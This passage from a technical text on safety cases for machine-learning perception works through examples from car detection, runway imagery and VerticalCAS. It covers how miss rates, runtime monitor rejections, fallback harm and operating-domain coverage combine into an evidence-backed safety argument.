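A safety case starts with a claim such as "the car rarely hits a stopped vehicle because of a missed detection". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. For this example, Salvi and colleagues sorted the operating conditions into ten groups and excluded the two in which the detector was unreliable. For the other eight, they multiplied how often each group occurred by how often the detector missed a relevant car, and added an allowance for sampling error. The total was a 23% chance of a miss.

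They assumed that the car drives at 40 km/h, meets a stopped vehicle every 500 m and crashes after every miss. This gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 per hour at 10 frames per second. That estimate is far too pessimistic because, by their own description, the system loses track of a vehicle only after nine misses in a row, and a crash takes five more. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about 1.3 in a billion. That is probably far too optimistic, because whatever hides a vehicle in one frame will often hide it in the next. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on how misses cluster in time, which single photographs cannot show.

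The calculation also leaves out harm caused by the response to an alarm. For each condition *c*, let $p_c$ be the share of inputs that arise under it, $h_c$ the chance that an accepted error causes harm, and $u_c$ the chance that the response to a rejection does. With safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC) measured per condition,

$$\text{harm per input} = \sum_c p_c\,\big[\mathrm{RH}_c\,h_c + (\mathrm{SG}_c + \mathrm{AC}_c)\,u_c\big]$$

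If *h* and *u* are the same for all images in the runway study, the expected harm is 0.202*h* without monitors and 0.105*h* + 0.408*u* with all three. The monitors therefore reduce expected harm only if *u* is less than about 0.24*h*, which means the fallback must be less than about a quarter as harmful as a wrong answer.

The sum has measured values only for conditions that the test data covers. Suppose the Good–Turing estimate is that 1.2% of future inputs will fall in combinations of conditions absent from the test data. The error rate there is unknown, so in the worst case every accepted answer is wrong. To keep these errors below 1 in 10,000 inputs, the monitor has to reject more than 99% of the inputs in those combinations. An ODD monitor can do this if it admits only combinations that the data covers and sensors measure every condition. For the VerticalCAS data, which covered 2.62%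 of the relevant cells, such a monitor would reject almost the whole grid, so the only practical remedy would be to collect more data.

Each part of the argument rests on an assumption of its own:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD describes where the system will work | Expert review, records of past incidents | No important condition is missing from the list |
| The data covers the ODD | Counts of occupied cells or pairs in the test set | Inputs in the same cell are alike, and their labels are right |
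| Accepted answers are rarely wrong | Error counts on independent cases, with the rule of three | Operation resembles the test, and the network does not change |
| The monitor rejects harmful faults | Tests with injected and held-out faults | Real faults resemble the tested ones |
| The response to an alarm is safe | Simulations and trials of the complete system | The fallback has enough time and does not need the faulty sensor |

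Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for missing evidence for another. A million accepted images without an error do not show that the monitor will recognise a fogged lens if none of the images were taken through one. Schotschneider and colleagues stress that monitors complement offline testing but cannot replace it. A better score would not be enough either, because Li and colleagues showed that some unfamiliar inputs produce the same features as familiar ones.

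Hodge and colleagues add that a safety case must stay valid while the system is in use, so the system should log any evidence that contradicts it. For example, if a monitor rejected 1% of inputs in testing but rejects 5% in service, operation no longer resembles the test, so the error limit from the rule of three no longer applies, even if nobody has yet seen a harmful error.
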